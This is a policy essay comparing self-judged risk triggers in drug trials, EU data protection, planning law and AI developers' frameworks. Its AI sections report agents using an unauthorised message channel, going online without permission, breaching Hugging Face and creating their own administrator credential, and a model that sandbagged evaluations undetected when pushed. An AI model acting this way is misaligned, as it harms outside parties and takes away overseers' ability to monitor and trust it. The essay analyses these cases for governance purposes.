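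Under that rule, Biotrial's transfer letter would have been enough to stop the Monday doses. The people running the trial still judge what counts as "possibly related", but the rule places the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Some AI developers use a similar "cannot rule out" rule.

The man who died had already taken his last dose, so stopping on Sunday night would not have saved him. It would have spared the five others on the drug a sixth dose. Four of those five developed serious neurological problems, but the inspectors did not establish how much the extra dose contributed.

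### England's Test and Trace programme

In the English case, the rule was clearer and the harm less visible. On 28 May 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, the British government launched NHS Test and Trace. Contact tracers asked people who had tested positive to give their date of birth, their household members, the places they had been and the names of anyone they had been close to. The government was the data controller, so it had to judge whether the programme needed a data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

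That judgment should have taken a few minutes. Large-scale processing of health data is one of the three cases in which the GDPR always requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), and the law contains no general exemption for emergencies. Officials must have known about the requirement, because the health service had published a DPIA earlier that month for a trial of a contact-tracing app on the Isle of Wight.

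The Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, threatened legal action. In July 2020 government lawyers conceded in reply that the law required a DPIA for the programme and that the government had launched it without completing one. The department of health said that it had built a large system rapidly in response to an unprecedented pandemic, and that it had no evidence of anyone using the data unlawfully.

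Officials could have written a short DPIA while others hired and trained the contact tracers, then revised it as the programme changed. Urgency was a serious concern, because every week without contact tracing allowed more infections and a long delay for paperwork could have led to deaths, but a DPIA doesn't have to take long. The programme also depended on people being willing to name their friends and partners to a stranger on the phone. A published account of what would happen to those names might have helped persuade them.

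The government's other argument is weaker. A DPIA is supposed to find risks before anyone misuses the data, so the absence of known misuse seven weeks later doesn't show that the programme could do without one. Doing one might have led the government to question its plan to keep records of infected people for 20 years, which it cut to eight after the campaigners' challenge. The government undertook to complete the missing DPIA under the existing rule, which didn't need to change.

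### Different causes, different remedies

At Derrybrien the first mistake came from a gap in the list of projects, in Rennes nobody had set a stopping rule in advance, and in England officials were in a hurry. A remedy for one of these problems would have done little for the others. A longer list of projects wouldn't help a doctor decide when to stop dosing, and neither a list nor a stopping rule would have helped with Test and Trace, where the condition for an assessment was already clear.

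In each case, the decision-makers acted without completing a risk assessment. The Irish authorities read the directive in a way that made one unnecessary, Biotrial's staff did not assess the risk, and the British government went ahead before finishing its assessment. Better methods of estimating risk would therefore have made little difference. The activity also continued by default in each case. If the protocol in Rennes had required a doctor to sign a statement each morning that nobody in the group had suffered a serious reaction, the trial would have stopped without that signature.

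In Rennes and in England, the organisation running the activity decided whether it met the threshold for a risk assessment. At Derrybrien, a public authority made that decision, badly and more than once, so the cases don't all involve developers judging themselves.

### The limits of inference from failures

A landslide and a death led to the first two investigations, and a threatened lawsuit exposed the third. Because these cases became known through something going wrong, they can't show how often people miss triggers, and the same is true of fines. Suppose staff ignore warnings in some trials, and one of those trials ends in disaster. They might have ignored warnings in ten trials, each with a 10% chance of disaster, or in 1,000, each with a 0.1% chance. An inquiry into the one disaster wouldn't establish how many other trials had gone ahead despite a warning.

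These case reports also can't show that a feature of the failed cases caused the failure. D'Autume and Duhamel found that the trial protocol, which lacked a stopping rule, followed common practice, and the last accidents of comparable gravity they knew of had happened in London in 2006. Many trials with equally loose rules must therefore have ended safely. The missing rule can't be enough on its own to cause an accident, though it may have made this one worse.

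Hindsight also affects how investigators judge what people knew. The man in Rennes had several minor complaints on Sunday before he became visibly ill. The inspectors accepted that one of these could be recognised as neurological only in retrospect, and they did not criticise his care up to his transfer. They did criticise the decision to dose the other volunteers on Monday, based on what Biotrial already knew by then.

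The revised guideline will sometimes halt a trial because a volunteer has an illness that the drug didn't cause but that doctors can't immediately explain. An unnecessary halt delays a drug and may waste a trial, but government inspectors don't investigate it, so reports of failures don't show how much harm excess caution does. To find out whether the new rule does more good than harm, researchers would need records of every trial in which a volunteer went to hospital, including those in which staff kept dosing and nobody else fell ill.

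## Case reports from AI developers

AI developers publish some of their threshold judgments even when nothing has gone wrong, so the public record covers more than accident reports do. It includes minor lapses and cautious decisions as well as one serious break-in, but the developers write most of it themselves.

### Anthropic's weak tests in 2024

When Anthropic replaced the first version of its policy in October 2024, it also reviewed how well it had followed that version. It found four shortcomings, including a round of tests that it finished three days late.

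A more serious problem was that Anthropic ran some of its tests without basic techniques that often improve a model's performance, such as asking it to reason step by step or letting it try a task several times and counting the best attempt.

Suppose a company treats a model as dangerous if it completes at least half of a set of tasks, and the model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at each task. With one attempt per task, it would score about 10% and pass as safe. With ten attempts per task, it would score about 65% and cross the threshold. A model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts would still score about 10% with ten attempts per task, so weak testing matters much less when a model is far below the threshold.

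Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, which is plausible if they were that far below the threshold. Outsiders would have struggled to find the problem because the company had recorded it in an internal report.

The other two shortcomings were in the design of the tests. In one field of risk, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer its policy called for, because its techniques could not predict abilities with that much confidence. For autonomy, a model's ability to act without human help, it had changed the test's tasks but had not amended the policy that listed them. The company believed the new tasks were better and that the policy was ambiguous about whether it needed amending. The new tasks may well have been better, but a developer that can change its tasks without notice could also pick ones its models are more likely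 to fail.

Anthropic concluded that all four shortcomings had posed minimal risk. It decided that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to keep better track of whether it was following them.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. They included stronger protection against theft, and filters to stop people from using the model to help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic activated the safeguards as a precaution. It had not established that the model could give dangerous help with such weapons, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for its previous models.

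The company had published plans for these safeguards seven months earlier, which presumably made it easier to be cautious. A developer without safeguards ready would have had to hold the model back while it built them, and would have had a stronger reason to decide that the model was safe.

On 14 May, about a week before the release, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a foreign state. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic described the revision as minor, but it shows that a developer can control what a trigger requires as well as when it applies, so a cautious threshold judgment doesn't guarantee an equally cautious response.

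### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI made two threshold judgments about GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, and treated doubt differently in each. It was the first model OpenAI released as High in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

OpenAI uses three tests as early warnings: professional hacking puzzles, a measure of how consistently a model can exploit flaws in web applications, and a complete attack on a simulated network. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, a model that passes all three is not necessarily High because, for example, the puzzles have scripted solutions and the simulated network lacks the defences of a well-protected target. But GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all, so OpenAI could not rule out that it was High.

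Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency, scoring 87% on that test compared with the new model's 90%. If each model made three attempts at the same 34 challenges, the difference was about three attempts out of 102. OpenAI also considered other evidence, so those attempts may not have decided the matter, but they show how close a model can come to a threshold without triggering anything.

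The dispute was about what the High rating required. OpenAI's framework calls for models with high cyber ability to have safeguards against misalignment, such as deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

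OpenAI replied that the framework requires these safeguards only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to operate independently for extended periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the system card. It also judged that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no definitive test for this autonomy, so the company relied on substitute tests and the opinion of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

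The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could establish this, because the company's previous, less advanced model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found nothing ambiguous in them.

Even if OpenAI's reading of the framework is right, the company applied a different standard to each ability. On cybersecurity, it accepted the stricter rating because it couldn't rule out the ability. On autonomy, it accepted weaker evidence that the ability was absent, though it said it had no definitive test. If it had applied the "cannot rule out" rule to both, it would probably have needed the extra safeguards. OpenAI also advertised the model as suited to long-running tasks, which weakens its case, although finishing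 a long coding job for a user is different from operating alone for days.

One would expect a developer to resolve a borderline case this way when the stricter answer is burdensome. But this is only one case, and OpenAI's experts may have been right about the model.

The wording also matters legally, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed. In February the state attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

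### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during testing. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for about six weeks.

In late May, one team noticed an AI agent sending messages through an unauthorised channel, and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

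The agents' activity then knocked out an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July and resumed the evaluations after making repairs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message channel or how significant the agents' communication was. Three groups had each dealt with part of the same problem, and nobody had put the parts together.

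OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alarm on 19 July prompted an investigation, and a day later OpenAI found evidence that its own models were responsible.

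The company has conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. The decision of 27 June is easier to understand given that the evaluation asked models to attack software, so staff expected some suspicious activity. Judging them fairly would require knowing how many similar alarms in other tests had come to nothing. A fixed rule might have worked better. If any unauthorised contact with the internet had automatically stopped a test, nobody would have had to judge how serious it was, and the evaluations would have stopped in May.

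OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards it uses for released models, and it believes from later tests that they would have prevented the breach. It had left them off to measure the models' full abilities. That is a good reason to remove filters that block dangerous requests, but a weaker reason not to monitor the models, since monitoring a test needn't change the score. OpenAI says its monitoring at the time concentrated on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The people who decided where to monitor had therefore already made a threshold judgment, long before anyone saw an alarm.

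### Whether the prototype was Critical

An internal research prototype carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, played a smaller part. Within days, critics argued that the models had met the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical. That rating would have required OpenAI to stop developing them further until it had specified adequate safeguards.

*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the models found flaws that nobody knew about, combined them into an attack and worked for days without human direction. Johnston thought the models were Critical on a plain reading, and Calvin said it looked "awfully like" it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the incident didn't reach the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold works.

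Johnston also recognized that OpenAI could dispute this, because the framework refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and it is unclear whether those used against Hugging Face were severe enough. A strict reader might want proof that a model can take control of the core of a computer's operating system.

That objection applies to only one of the framework's two conditions, and either is enough. The other condition, a novel attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal, has no explicit severity requirement. OpenAI could still question whether Hugging Face was a hardened target or whether the strategy was novel. Its researchers' instructions to the agents would help settle whether the goal was high-level, but Forlini found that OpenAI had left them out of its technical report.

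A risk rating also depends on what counts as "the model". Many copies of the prototype worked together, and OpenAI thinks they did much more than any one copy could have done alone. A rating based on a single copy would not have reflected this. Anyone who can run one copy of a model can usually run many, so the definition should cover what the copies can do together.

The attack might also have been less exceptional than it seemed. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026), a commentary for the research group Epoch AI, argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested that frontier models could carry out such an attack. If so, OpenAI had reason to expect this behaviour when it designed the test. But the company could also argue in its defence that an attack experts already expected from existing models belongs at High.

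OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. In a later update, on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) described the main model as a research prototype that it had never intended to release and had now deactivated. It promised a review under the Preparedness Framework once its investigation was complete. On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it had assessed "previous models", including Sol, at High, but it did not mention the prototype. On 1 September it called Astra the first model it was designating Critical. OpenAI had therefore not designated the prototype Critical by then, but it is unclear from these announcements whether it had given the prototype a lower rating or none.

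The framework may never have required OpenAI to assess the prototype, because its main trigger is release and it covers internal agents only if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems. However, OpenAI's first announcement of the breach called the prototype "even more capable" than Sol, which suggests it might have qualified. The framework also requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", as OpenAI puts it. The company can't reliably meet that requirement unless it also rates models it does not plan to release.

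The breach also revived the February dispute. Johnston argued that the models in the July incident clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. That is a fair question about those models, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model.

### Astra

OpenAI was more cautious with Astra. It announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity, less than a day after reaching that conclusion. As a result, a significant amount of work on Astra had to wait until it met the new security requirements. OpenAI had already paused some frontier training for two weeks after the breach, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

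Over the next few weeks, OpenAI gathered more evidence. Astra had a perfect score on a public test, but some of the answers might have been in its training data, so the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in a widely used piece of browser software. Astra scored much higher than Sol on it and found two further flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

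This evidence suggests how OpenAI interprets its own definition. One of the two conditions requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, but the announcement describes successful attacks on only a few, which OpenAI presumably took as representative of many others. Critics could ask why it didn't interpret the prototype's attack on a real company's systems as generously. A reasonable answer would be that browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software, so breaking into them is stronger evidence of ability than breaking into a website.

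OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach. But Axios reports that on 19 July, during a separate test, another internal model from the same family created an administrator credential for itself inside OpenAI's systems. This was 18 days before the company concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in Astra. The other model had used material that earlier agents left behind, so the episode is weak evidence of its hacking ability, but it was still a good reason to test the rest of the family soon.

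On 3 September, two days after confirming the rating, OpenAI released Astra with additional safeguards. In a test modelled on the breach, Sol without its usual safeguards had tried to attack off-limits systems in 56% of runs, and Astra had in none. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was worse in one respect, because when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately perform badly in an evaluation without being caught.

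So far OpenAI has found this mostly when it tells the model to do it, and Astra otherwise violates restrictions less often than Sol. The finding still complicates threshold judgments, because a developer that rules out an ability based on a low score is assuming that the model tried. If future models can hide what they can do, even the developer's own test results may not show that a trigger was missed.

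Later in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

OpenAI had unusual incentives by then. In August the attorney general of Alabama had sent it a subpoena over the breach, and other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios. Another incident would have damaged the company far more than the first. Its caution over GPT-6.1 fits the theory that developers apply triggers more strictly when they expect scrutiny, though OpenAI may simply have learned from the breach.

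### The outside assessment

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the breach at OpenAI's invitation. They spent six days at the company over three visits and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

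OpenAI asked them to study the models' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that nothing OpenAI removed was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

The researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and they say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction choices. The concern was realistic, because developers have no general duty to let outsiders study such an incident in this detail. The researchers stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI for sharing so much.

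The assessment provides good independent evidence of what the models did, but much less about how people at OpenAI judged the risk. The explanation of why staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June still comes from the company. In Rennes, by contrast, government inspectors asked the trial's staff why they had given the other volunteers another dose, and published the answers along with their own criticism.

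### Why there is no miss rate

The table sorts the main judgments by type. A judgment is precautionary if the developer took a stricter course than its evidence clearly required, disputed if outsiders argued that it was wrong, and revised if the developer later changed its approach or conceded that it could have acted differently.

| Date | Developer's judgment | What followed | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
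| 2024 | Anthropic considered the risk from its weak tests minimal | It kept its conclusion but changed its testing rules | Revised (method only) |
| May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its weapons threshold | Stricter safeguards | Precautionary |
| February 2026 | Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold | It published a sabotage risk report anyway | Precautionary |
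| February 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity | Safeguards against misuse | Precautionary |
| February 2026 | OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy | The Midas Project said the company had skipped required safeguards | Disputed |
| June 2026 | OpenAI's on-call staff let an evaluation continue | Breach in July; OpenAI conceded that it could have responded earlier | Revised |
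| July to September 2026 | OpenAI did not designate the prototype Critical | Critics argued that it met the definition | Disputed |
| August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity | Pauses and tighter security; OpenAI confirmed the rating in September | Precautionary |
| September 2026 | OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in alignment tests | It shelved the release | Precautionary |

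Five of the nine judgments are precautionary, but this doesn't show that developers usually err on the side of caution. Companies have good reason to announce careful decisions, whereas a mistaken all-clear becomes public only if somebody notices it. Outsiders learned about the prototype because it attacked another company. They might never have heard of it if it had been just as capable but stayed within its test.

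The number of cases in which a model really crossed a threshold is also unknown, as was the number of New York employers that needed an audit. Two wrong clearances would mean a miss rate of 10% if there were 20 such cases, but 50% if there were only four.

Publishing every rating would not be enough either. Someone else would have to judge the same models, including those the company never releases, and decide what "many" and "novel" mean. That could be hard. The prototype's attack is among the most closely studied events in AI safety, and people can still argue about whether it met the definition.

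Precautionary judgments are just as hard to count. Anthropic activated its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without having established whether the model had crossed the threshold. The activation may have been needless or correct, and the company had no obligation to find out which.

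## Evidence on triggers decided by outsiders

When the law requires every case to go to an outsider, researchers can count how often the outsider disagrees with the developer. They cannot do this for AI models that only their makers have rated, or for Australian woodland that farmers cleared without a referral. The longest such record comes from American drug trials.

### Compulsory filing for drug trials

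Before 1963, a company could test a new drug on Americans without telling the FDA. The manufacturer Merrell gave thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors under these rules, although the FDA had not approved it for sale. After the drug turned out to cause severe birth defects, Congress changed the law, and since 1963 sponsors have had to file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA.

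In the 2013 fiscal year, the FDA's main drug centre received 1,410 initial applications for drug trials. Each sponsor had judged its trial ready to start, but reviewers put 125 of the applications (8.9%) on hold within 30 days. The most common objections concerned the drug's chemistry and manufacture, followed by clinical problems and then the results of animal studies. Companies and academic researchers had similar hold rates, which suggests that commercial pressure was not the main cause of the holds.

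More than half of the held applications became active within a year, so many of the problems were fixable. Because of the hold, sponsors had to fix them before anyone took the drug.

The 8.9% is how often reviewers rejected a sponsor's view that a trial was ready. It is not a miss rate, because all these sponsors had filed. The rate would probably be higher if sponsors didn't know the FDA would review their files. The FDA can also impose a hold because an application leaves out information needed to assess the risk, so not every hold prevented a dangerous trial.

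The other 1,285 applications went ahead after waiting up to 30 days each, a total of at most 38,550 days, or about 308 days for each hold. The actual delay is shorter, because a sponsor can sign up hospitals and train staff in the meantime.

Holds have become more common. The FDA imposed an average of 557 a year between 2011 and 2016, 664 a year over the next five years, and 747 in 2022, according to agency records that the Wall Street Journal obtained and the blog Awesome Capital (2024) summarises. These totals presumably include holds on trials that were already running and on applications to other parts of the FDA. Between 2014 and 2021, holds rose by 66% and applications by 43%, so holds per application rose by about 16%. Reviewers may have become stricter, or sponsors may have proposed riskier treatments.

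The review also misses dangers that nobody yet understands. In 1993, five of the 15 patients in a trial of fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug, died of its side effects, although the trial ran under an IND. The drug damaged the liver only after weeks of treatment, and earlier studies had not made the danger clear.

A sponsor that doesn't file escapes the review. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, died after inhaling the chemical hexamethonium in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. An IRB had approved the study, but the investigators had not filed an IND, and the FDA later concluded that they should have. Sponsors can also lawfully avoid the wait by running their first trial abroad. In Australia, most trials need an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator, which doesn't normally evaluate them first.

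### Prior checking in the EU institutions

The EU's own institutions moved from outside review to self-assessment. *Regulation (EC) No 45/2001 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) required "prior checking" of data processing likely to present specific risks. An institution had to notify the EDPS, its data protection supervisor, which then issued an opinion. The rule covered any processing of data on health or suspected offences, or meant to evaluate a person's ability, efficiency or conduct.

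An institution still had to recognise that its processing fell into one of these categories. But a data protection officer who was in doubt had to ask the EDPS, which decided whether the case needed checking. The EDPS received six such questions in 2017, according to its *Annual Report 2017* (2018). Few of today's rules that rely on developers' judgment require anyone to refer doubtful cases in this way.

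In December 2018 a new regulation abolished prior checking. Institutions now decide for themselves whether they need a data protection impact assessment, and consult the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) only if a high risk would remain after safeguards. The number of cases they sent to the EDPS fell steeply. The figures for the later years come from the European Commission's *First report on the application of the Data Protection Regulation* (2022).

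| Year | Rule | Cases sent to the EDPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Prior checking | 65 |
| 2016 | Prior checking | 65 |
| 2017 | Prior checking | 124 |
| 2019 | Consultation if high risk remains | 0 |
| 2020 | Consultation if high risk remains | 1 |
| 2021 | Consultation if high risk remains | 4 |

From 2005 to 2017, the EDPS issued an average of about 83 prior-check opinions a year, with a low of 42 and a high of 144.

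Most of the lost cases were routine. In 2017, 83% of the 124 notifications concerned administrative procedures such as recruitment and annual appraisals. The Commission describes many of the old notifications as very similar to one another, and a supervisor learns little from reading near-identical cases. The other 17%, about 21 notifications, concerned the institutions' core work, such as running programmes or investigating fraud. There was one consultation in 2020 and four in 2021, far fewer than even those 21.

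The condition for involving the EDPS changed along with who decided whether it was met, so the drop can't all be attributed to self-triggering. Prior checking applied to any processing in a risky category, however good the safeguards were, whereas consultation applies only to the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. An institution that encrypted its medical files and let only two doctors read them would have had to notify the EDPS under the old rule, but might rightly decide not to consult it under the new one.

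The institutions reported that, from 2019 to 2021, they used this discretion to accept the remaining risk in 157 cases (about 91%), consult the EDPS in 11 and abandon the project in four. The EDPS counted only five prior consultations over the same period, perhaps because some institutions had included informal requests for advice.

The decision to accept the risk may have been correct in all 157 cases, but checking would require someone to review the files, which the EDPS has begun to do. Its 2024 survey asked institutions for recent DPIAs where they had decided not to consult it. One reason for the survey was the small number of prior consultations (EDPS, 2024).

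The EDPS did not become less active overall. Institutions reported seven data breaches to it in 2018 and 121 in 2020, an increase due mainly to the new regulation, which required them to report breaches. The EDPS also gained the power to impose fines but had not used it by 2022. In 2019 it temporarily banned the EU's asylum agency from monitoring social media, and the agency stopped. Its staff also grew, so a shrinking office does not explain the drop in cases.

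Prior consultation has since become more common in policing. In 2025 the EDPS issued eight opinions after Europol, the EU's police agency, consulted it about new or significantly changed systems, according to the EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The opinions covered machine-learning tools that sort seized data, searches of border databases and a tool for analysing blockchain records. Europol withdrew one request. It also paused a consultation on software that finds and blurs children's faces, because nobody had settled which legal rules applied to training the software on images from open sources. Europol will have to update its impact assessment before it consults the EDPS again on that software. For Europol at least, outside review still happens before a system is in use and can delay it.

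Institutions can also leave the consultation to someone else when they share a project. In 2025 the European Central Bank asked whether one authority could consult for all those jointly responsible for banking supervision data. The EDPS answered that the ECB would still have to meet its own duty if a national authority consulted its own regulator. Without that answer, each partner might have assumed that another had already consulted.

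### Lists and size limits

A size limit takes the decision away from the developer and gives it to whoever sets the limit. The EU's Court of Justice first restricted how countries may set such limits in 1996, in case C-72/95. Kraaijeveld, a Dutch contractor, had objected to a plan to strengthen a dyke because it would have cut the business off from navigable water. Dutch law required an environmental impact assessment only for dykes at least 5 km long with a cross-section of at least 250 square metres. The court held that a country may not set a limit so high that, in practice, it exempts all projects of one type in advance, unless all the exempted projects, taken together, are unlikely to have significant effects.

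The court went further in 1999, in case C-392/96. Ireland required an EIA for peat extraction only from 50 hectares, and had similar limits for forestry and for turning wild land into farmland. The limits took no account of location, so extracting peat from 40 hectares didn't require an EIA even if the bog was rare. The court ruled that a country exceeds its discretion if it considers only the size of projects and not their nature and location.

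Ireland's record shows that a badly chosen threshold can exempt harmful projects. No peat extraction project there had ever had an EIA, which Ireland didn't dispute, although machines had greatly intensified the work and bogs of conservation value were disappearing. This could happen even if developers acted in good faith. If five neighbouring companies each drained 49 hectares, they would destroy 245 hectares of bog without triggering an EIA. The court therefore also required countries to prevent developers from avoiding the rules by splitting projects, and to consider the combined effect of several projects.

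Public authorities split projects too. In 2004, the court ruled against Spain in case C-227/01 for building a 13.2 km section of the railway between Valencia and Tarragona without an EIA. Spain argued that a section this short was not a long-distance railway line. The court replied that accepting this argument would let a country avoid the directive by dividing a long line into short pieces. The same tactic was used with the 19 km road sections in the training manual, but here the state was both the developer and the authority meant to prevent splitting.

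These rulings improved the limits but brought back some of the judgment that limits are meant to remove. An official can measure a bog in an afternoon, but deciding whether it is ecologically sensitive, or whether two neighbouring projects are really one, takes expertise, and people can dispute the answer. A practical compromise is to use a numerical limit for clear cases and to examine smaller projects individually in listed sensitive areas.

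Solar developers in England adjusted their projects to a legal limit. Under the Planning Act 2008, a solar farm that could generate more than 50 megawatts needed consent from a government minister after a national examination. For smaller farms, developers applied to the local council. Many proposed farms of 49.9 megawatts, and the government acknowledged that the limit was distorting the market.

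Solar farms below 50 megawatts were not exempt from environmental assessment, because councils screen solar farms too. Staying below the limit let developers avoid a longer and more expensive examination. The limit therefore determined who examined a project and how thoroughly, and the clustering shows how strongly developers respond even to that difference.

A 49.9-megawatt farm also doesn't necessarily cover less land than it otherwise would have. The limit applies to the power that leaves the farm after inverters have converted it to alternating current. A developer can install more panels than the inverters can handle on a sunny day, which produces more electricity in cloudy weather and takes up more land, without raising the official capacity. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who misreported pollution that had not changed, English solar developers had no need to misreport anything, because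 the official measure leaves out the area the panels cover, which matters most to the neighbours.

The government first proposed raising the limit to 150 megawatts but settled on 100, which took effect at the end of 2025. Developers who had held their farms down to 49.9 megawatts could then build larger ones without entering the national process. If the old limit caused the clustering, new proposals should spread out between 50 and 100 megawatts, and some should gather just below 100. Solar farms take years to plan, so it is too early to tell. Because of the higher limit, councils also now decide on projects that used to go to a minister, and councils usually have fewer specialists.

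### Referral by the public and by ministers

Public referral can catch projects that a size limit or a developer's own judgment has missed. In Western Australia, anyone can refer a significant proposal to the Environmental Protection Authority, which normally has 28 days to decide whether to assess it. Officials who have to approve part of a project must refer it if it appears significant.

The aluminium company Alcoa had mined the state's jarrah forests for decades under rolling plans approved by the government. In 2023 a conservation group, the WA Forest Alliance, referred the company's latest mine plans to the authority, which decided that December to assess them. The public referral triggered a full assessment of a kind that decades of official approvals had not. But the state government also gave Alcoa an exemption that let it continue mining, under conditions, during the assessment.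 A trigger does much less good if the activity can continue while it is being assessed, especially when the activity is clearing forest.

The group that used this power had members, funds and expertise, and had been watching the bauxite mines for years. Mines are visible from the air, but software is much harder for outsiders to observe. A rejected job applicant can't see the software that scored the application, and hardly anyone outside an AI company can see a model in training. Public referral is therefore a much better safeguard for land than for data or software, unless the law also obliges companies to publish what they are doing.

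In England, a minister can also "call in" a planning application and decide it instead of the council. Councils decide several hundred thousand applications a year, and ministers typically call in no more than a few dozen, mostly because of their political or national importance rather than environmental risk. A separate power is more relevant to self-triggering. Anyone can write to the minister to ask for a ruling on whether a project needs an EIA, and that ruling replaces the council's.

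Canada's experience shows that a minister's decision can be less durable than a rule. The federal list covers new highways only if they need at least 75 km of new land, so it excluded Highway 413, a planned motorway near Toronto that is a little under 60 km long. Environmental groups asked the federal environment minister to designate the highway anyway, and in May 2021 the minister did, citing threatened species along the route.

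The designation never led to a completed federal assessment. In October 2023 the Supreme Court found much of the underlying law unconstitutional because it reached too far into provincial matters. The federal and Ontario governments then agreed to drop the designation, and a court set it aside in April 2024. For three years, the project had neither a federal assessment nor a clear exemption from one. This uncertainty is a fair complaint against discretionary triggers, since a developer can check a list before choosing a route but can't predict a minister's decision.

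### Computing power as a trigger

AI laws use computing power as a threshold, much as planning laws use hectares. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Many took considerably fewer. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. This matters because California's law counts those stages too.

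California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below that threshold. If Anthropic has trained even one model above it, the company is a frontier developer and must publish a safety framework. But the law requires a report only for each new frontier model, so a model below the threshold doesn't need one, however capable it is. Anthropic may publish the same information voluntarily, but the law doesn't require it to continue.

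The European threshold of 10^25 operations is ten times lower than California's and probably covers most of the models in McCandlish's disclosure. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, for example, would be below the Californian threshold but above the European one. However, the disclosure gives no lower bound, so some of the models could also be below 10^25.

Better training methods will push more models below both figures. In the same discussion, the commentator Vladimir Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's most capable models, might have needed 3 × 10^26 operations, and that newer methods get about three times as much out of each operation. A developer could then train an equally capable model with 10^26 operations. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than that, so this one would fall just outside the law.

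| Threefold improvements since Fable 5.0 | Operations needed for the same ability | Above California's 10^26? | Above the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| One | 1 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
| Two | 3.3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Three | 1.1 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Four | 3.7 × 10^24 | No | No |

The starting threshold is a guess, but the same number of operations clearly produces a more capable model each year. A threshold that lawmakers never revise will therefore miss increasingly capable models. Similarly, Ireland's limit for peat extraction stayed the same while machines made extraction more destructive per hectare.

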